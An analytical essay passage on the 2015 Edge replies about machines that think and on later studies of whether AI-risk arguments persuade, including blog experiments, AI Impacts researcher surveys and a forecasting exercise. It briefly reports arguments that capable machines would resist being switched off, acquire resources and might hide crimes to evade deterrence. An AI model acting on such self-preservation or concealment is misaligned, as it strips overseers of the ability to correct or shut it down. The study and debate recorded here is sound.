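Other contributors wrote about more immediate dangers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan worried about algorithms that work well for reasons nobody understands. Their example on Edge was a system that has learned from millions of small consumer loans which applications to grant. It may do this better than any person, but only inside what they called its comfort zone, whose limits are hard to identify. Given the records of a few thousand complicated businesses, it would soon perform poorly. Nobody can give an executive a satisfying answer about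 whether a system that works in Britain will also work in Brazil. A customer who asks how to do better next year can only learn to make the application look more like the ones that succeeded.

They allowed that people "may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machine intelligence", but said people should first worry about putting machines in charge of decisions they are not intelligent enough to make.

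That order made sense for a bank or a regulator in 2015, but the question about Brazil has the same structure as Yudkowsky's smiling faces. In both, a rule fits every example it came from, and nobody knows what it will do elsewhere. Research on one problem may well help with the other, so work on the second doesn't have to wait until the first is solved. Russell made this connection most clearly on Edge, using household robots and self-driving cars as examples. His was the best answer any of the nine gave to readers who cared about nearer harms.

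The security expert Bruce Schneier described a program that two Swiss artists had set up to spend $100 in bitcoin every week on a random item from an online black market. It bought jeans, trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera, along with ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. The program's instructions evidently left out legality, as the objectives Russell described leave out variables that people care about.

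Schneier's own concern was the law, which works largely by deterrence. He wrote on Edge that threatening to destroy a machine will have no effect unless its designers have deliberately given it a self-preservation function. Omohundro's essay contradicts this. If most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, the threat could work on a machine with no such function, though the machine might only learn to hide its crimes.

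Norvig thought that rapid job losses were the most serious concern about future AI. In *Human Responsibility For Machines That Think*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2015) also asked how people would support themselves and spend their time once machines did the work. She wrote that machines' values would depend "at least initially" on the people who make them, but like Bach, who used the same words, she did not say what would happen later. None of these writers called the more distant danger unreal, but they had only about 700 words each and chose the problem they knew best.

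### Did the critics misunderstand, or disagree?

Some of the resistance may have been to the people making the argument. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled a panel on the long-term future of AI that the AAAI, the field's main professional association, held in 2008 and 2009. Selman reported that its members saw no great urgency. The warnings of risk had come from outside AI, and the panel felt they were alarmist and perhaps over-hyped.

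By 2015 the advocates had better credentials, but there were still few of them and they knew one another. Bensinger (2015) compiled a list of 32 essays for MIRI in *What to think about machines that think*, and the list reappeared in November on the website of Tegmark's institute. An outsider could fairly wonder how many of the advocates' judgements were independent. None of the nine essays answers that suspicion, and it would be hard to answer in an essay. However, the suspicion does not explain why Norvig was unpersuaded, since he had written a textbook with one of the advocates.

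Bostrom and Tallinn offered their own explanations. Bostrom wrote that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of recent work on superintelligence, and that people tend to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché. Tallinn, in a passage that MIRI excerpted, thought AI safety was harder to popularise than biosafety because people have poor intuitions about nonhuman minds.

The essays partly support Bostrom's explanation that contributors were unpersuaded mainly because they were unfamiliar with the argument. Brooks, Draves, Gershenfeld, Kosko and Schank all rejected the worry without mentioning a machine that competently pursues a badly chosen goal. Norvig, Hillis, Bach and Bongard discussed where a machine's goals come from or what they might lead to, and all four granted part of the case.

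Some contributors may have known the arguments about what a capable machine would want and still left them out. A writer who thinks nobody is close to building such a machine has no reason to spend 700 words on its goals. Kosko could have written the same essay even if he had known Bostrom's book thoroughly.

Tallinn's opponents shared his diagnosis. Pinker accused the worriers of projecting the psychology of male primates onto machines. In *Why Is It Hard To Think About Thinking Machines?*, the psychologist Christopher Chabris (2015) noted that films and other entertainment often give such machines human shapes and human thoughts. If people have poor intuitions about nonhuman minds, that is a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster as well as of safety.

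At least three critics understood the argument and rejected one of its premises. Norvig doubted that intelligence confers as much power as the argument assumes. Dietterich denied that an intelligence explosion could happen by accident, and he had considered that a devious system might get around his proposed limits. Pinker thought that engineers would have time to build in safeguards. They objected to different steps, which suggests that an informed reader could reject the argument at several points.

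Many essays may share the worry only partly because small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose the full argument needs four premises, and a reader gives each an independent 80% chance of being true. The reader finds every step plausible but gives the conclusion only a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance, and can honestly report not being persuaded. Aguirre would have found that figure terrifying, because he wanted compelling reasons to rule a catastrophe out, while most of the critics asked whether one was likely. Brooks, Schank and Kosko gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted a 1% risk.

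According to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to take the subject more seriously about five years after the AAAI panel, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Bostrom's book came out at around the same time and may have helped, but Omohundro had published his argument about drives in 2007, before the panel met. The progress in machine perception did not persuade everyone either. Brooks considered the same advances but focused on a program's failure to find the baby.

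## Later tests of whether short arguments persuade

Nobody asked readers of the 2015 Edge replies for their views before and after reading, so the collection provides no evidence of whether its arguments persuade. Researchers have since shown people similar arguments and recorded their responses. The closest match is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The surveys used a passage Russell had written for Edge two months before the 2015 question.

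### Half a point among blog readers

In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had drafted an essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether it was better than the existing ones. His *AI Persuasion Experiment* invited the blog's readers to read an essay and answer some questions, and about 3,600 did. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* explains that the last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI could be dangerous: a post from the website Wait But Why, Alexander's own draft, one by Michael Cohen, and Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written theirs.

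About half of the readers also rated their concern about AI risk before they started. Average concern rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The effects of the four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another, but they did differ from the placebo's. An average rise of half a point could mean that every reader's rating changed slightly, or that one reader in six moved three points and the rest did not change. Some readers' ratings did rise by three points or more.

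Alexander also asked for ratings of separate steps in the argument.

| How likely is it that... (1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
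| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These readers most doubted that the transition would be very fast, which Bostrom's Edge essay asserted without argument. They were already fairly sure that a hostile superintelligence would win, so Norvig's main objection had little influence on them. No rating moved by more than 0.4, so the essays do not seem to have worked by removing one decisive doubt. Alexander thought that people who became more worried might simply have raised all their answers.

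A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained. By then roughly a third of the participants had dropped out, and if participants who had been persuaded were more likely to come back, the lasting effect was smaller than measured.

Cantor's essay is the one in the experiment that most resembles an Edge reply. By his own account it was about a fifth as long as the others, and it initially raised readers' concern almost as much. Its readers lost more of their new concern over the following month, which Alexander attributed to noise. A short argument may also be easier to forget, but one essay is not enough to separate the effect of length from that of style, which several readers disliked. One stopped reading where Cantor supposed that readers would expect an intelligent machine to see that paper clips are a stupid use of the world's resources. This reader had never expected that and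 felt patronised. Cantor replied that he considered the orthogonality thesis the main obstacle to persuading people. He had some reason to, since another participant found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a paper-clip maximizer intelligent at all. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty on Edge, where an explanation that some readers needed would have bored or annoyed others.

The participants were an unusual group. They had volunteered, only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% called themselves at least fairly familiar with it. The 38% with only a little familiarity are a better guide to how contributors who had not read Bostrom might respond. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly more than the increase among the other participants.

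Participants were also told the purpose of the experiment in the invitation. One commenter suggested that people had raised their ratings out of politeness towards a blogger they liked. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had asked what their essay had to do with AI risk, so they had evidently not recognised it as a placebo. But those readers had seen no argument about AI to be polite about, so the comparison with the placebo does not rule out politeness.

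Taken at face value, the result suggests that a few of the 2015 contributors might have shifted slightly if they had read one another's replies. A change of half a point would not have brought Brooks to Russell's position.

### Russell's argument in front of AI researchers

AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal.

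| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues, including those two | 2,778 | 15% |

Each person received a random selection of the questions, so fewer people answered any particular one. For example, 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022 answered a question about the priority of safety research.

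One set of questions began with a summary of Russell's argument. The summary comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), his November 2014 comment on Lanier's talk, not from his reply to the 2015 question. Its last part, about neglected variables and King Midas, matches the comment word for word. AI Impacts marked one cut and added a few words in brackets to say that the concern was about highly advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, also cites the comment.

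The summary includes the claim that capable systems will try to survive and acquire resources, but it does not mention extinction. The worst result in it is a solution that may be "highly undesirable", so respondents were judging something close to the modest version of Russell's case.

AI Impacts then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" It also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today and how hard the problem was, each compared with other problems in AI. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives all the answers for that year.

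| Importance | | Value of work today | | Difficulty | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
| Moderately important | 24% | As valuable | 33% | As hard | 29% |
| Very important | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

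82% thought the problem at least moderately important, and 60% thought work on it at least as valuable as work on other problems. Six years earlier, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had reported figures of about two thirds and one third. In 2023, 41% called the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field, while the other 46% chose one of the three lower answers. 36% thought it harder than other problems, and 21% thought it much harder. Respondents again did not generally think it more valuable to work on.

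Among the computing essays on Edge that address the worry, 65% grant at least part of it, which is close to the 2016 result. The match is partly luck, because a survey presents the argument to people who might otherwise have written about something else. Still, outright rejection appears to be a minority view in both.

Opinions about timing explain little about how important respondents consider Russell's problem. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share of respondents who rated the problem very important or higher fell from 58% to 54%.

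The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had treated these two questions as one in 2016. He asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years".

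### An important problem for somebody else

In 2022, 58% of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% thought the problem was very important but not more valuable to work on than others.

They may have been consistent. Most respondents also thought the problem was harder than others in the field, and a researcher can reasonably leave an important problem alone until progress seems possible. Bostrom's argument for recruiting people early was aimed at this position, but the survey's summary did not include that argument, so the survey cannot show whether it would have changed anyone's priorities.

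Support for safety research in general was much stronger. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. But AI Impacts defined such research broadly enough to include policy work and making algorithms easier to interpret, so a respondent could want more of it and still think Yudkowsky's value loading problem a waste of time. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, also pointed out that people who expect disaster may think the situation is hopeless and therefore not support safety research. Yudkowsky later came close to this view, at least about technical research.

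Answers to another question help explain how so many Edge contributors could dismiss the fear of AI. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% in 2022. Yet in both years, most respondents to a different question thought Russell had identified a very important problem. Researchers asked about "people's concerns" probably think of something other than Russell's argument.

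In 2016, 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they had in mind. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, eleven mentioned the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction. Brooks, Schank and Krause had made much the same complaints on Edge. A contributor who answered Brockman's broad question by attacking Hollywood might have considered Russell's paragraph fairly if someone had asked about it directly.

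### Who did not answer, and how the wording helped

Most of the researchers who received the surveys did not reply. In 2023, 54% of the people who saw Russell's argument rated it very important or higher, but only 15% of those contacted took part. The true figure would be about 8% if none of the non-respondents would have rated it that highly, and about 93% if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the true figure could be far from 54% if respondents differed from everyone else.

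AI Impacts took reasonable precautions against selection bias by describing the topic only vaguely in its invitations and by paying participants, $50 each in 2023. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) compared 406 respondents to the 2016 survey with 399 people who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. The 2023 comparison found larger differences. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Still, only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample was not made up mostly of people already worried about the subject.

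The wording is a more serious problem. The question about importance offered two versions of "no" and three of "yes", which probably pushed some undecided respondents towards agreement. The other two questions had a neutral middle answer, and opinion was much less favourable on the one about the value of working on the problem. AI Impacts also named Russell as the source of the argument and included no reply to it. Many respondents had presumably learned AI from his textbook. Alexander had removed the authors' names to avoid this kind of influence.

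AI Impacts also did not ask what people thought before they read the summary. A researcher who had worried about the problem for years could therefore give the same answer as one who had just learned of it. The surveys show how many people accepted the argument after reading it, but not how many it persuaded.

Small changes in wording affected other answers too. In 2022, one group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A second group gave 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Each group had only about 150 people, so the difference may be noise, but the inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method against its critics and mentions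 a further survey from 2024 whose results are still to come.

The surveys were not entirely independent of the risk-concerned contributors either. Several researchers behind the 2016 survey worked at Bostrom's institute, and Grace and colleagues thanked Tegmark and Tallinn for help with the later research. A sceptic would have trusted the same results more if they had come from Etzioni, though these ties do not make the answers wrong.

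The surveys are most relevant to the 32 essays that computing professionals wrote for the 2015 question, but even there the comparison is loose. The 2016 respondents had a median career of six years, whereas Edge mostly invited established people. Respondents with long experience were slightly less concerned in 2023, when 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, compared with 58% of all respondents. The surveys did not cover the psychologists, artists and journalists who wrote many of the other replies. They also do not show that the respondents forecast well. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but by late 2026 AI had solved many such problems.

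### Technical texts and unfamiliar terms

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers and asked how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The participants preferred texts written for people in their own field, usually by other machine-learning researchers, and preferred technical material to philosophical material. Russell's 2014 comment, one of the readings, ranked in the middle.

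With 28 people the exact ranking means little, but the general preference is plausible, and it suggests that several of the Edge essays would have appealed less to similar readers. Yudkowsky began with a bank robber and went on to Hume, and Bostrom gave numbered conclusions without the reasoning. Both were writing for a general audience, and an artist might have found their essays easier to follow than a text about neural networks. Nobody has run the same comparison with people like the other Edge contributors.

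Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned.

This fits Bostrom's complaint that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work, but it does not show that knowing it would have worried them more, because people who are already worried also read more about the subject. Slate Star Codex found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.47 between knowing about AI risk and thinking it important, so familiarity is associated with about 22% of the variation in concern. When Alexander gave people something to read, their views moved by only half a point. Familiar readers had probably read far more than one essay, so the two results are compatible, but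 the experiment gives some reason to suspect that worry leads people to read about AI risk at least as much as the reading makes them worry.

### Sceptics who had time to listen

Perhaps the contributors only needed more time and a chance to answer one another. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group were experts in the subject, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They spent several weeks discussing their reasons and looking for questions that could settle the dispute.

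Neither group moved much towards the other's view. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the institute expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

Grace and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting tournament that had shown a similar split. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The organisers used the label "expert" somewhat loosely. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) mentions that they invited an AI Impacts researcher as an AI expert although he was not one.

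The institute's participants had read the arguments, asked questions and heard the replies, so neither ignorance nor the length of an essay can explain most of their disagreement. That makes Norvig look less unusual. But the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, and people with weaker opinions may be easier to persuade, so its results don't show that the other critics on Edge were like him. Many respondents to the 2022 survey held opinions between the extremes. A quarter gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while nearly half gave it at least 10%.

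The two groups came closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100. The sceptics then gave a median chance of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity, and the concerned group gave 40%. The institute counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as severe harm, as well as extinction. Some of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could go badly wrong but expected it to take much longer or to fall short of extinction. They could have agreed with most of Russell's Edge essay without seeing the problem as an emergency.
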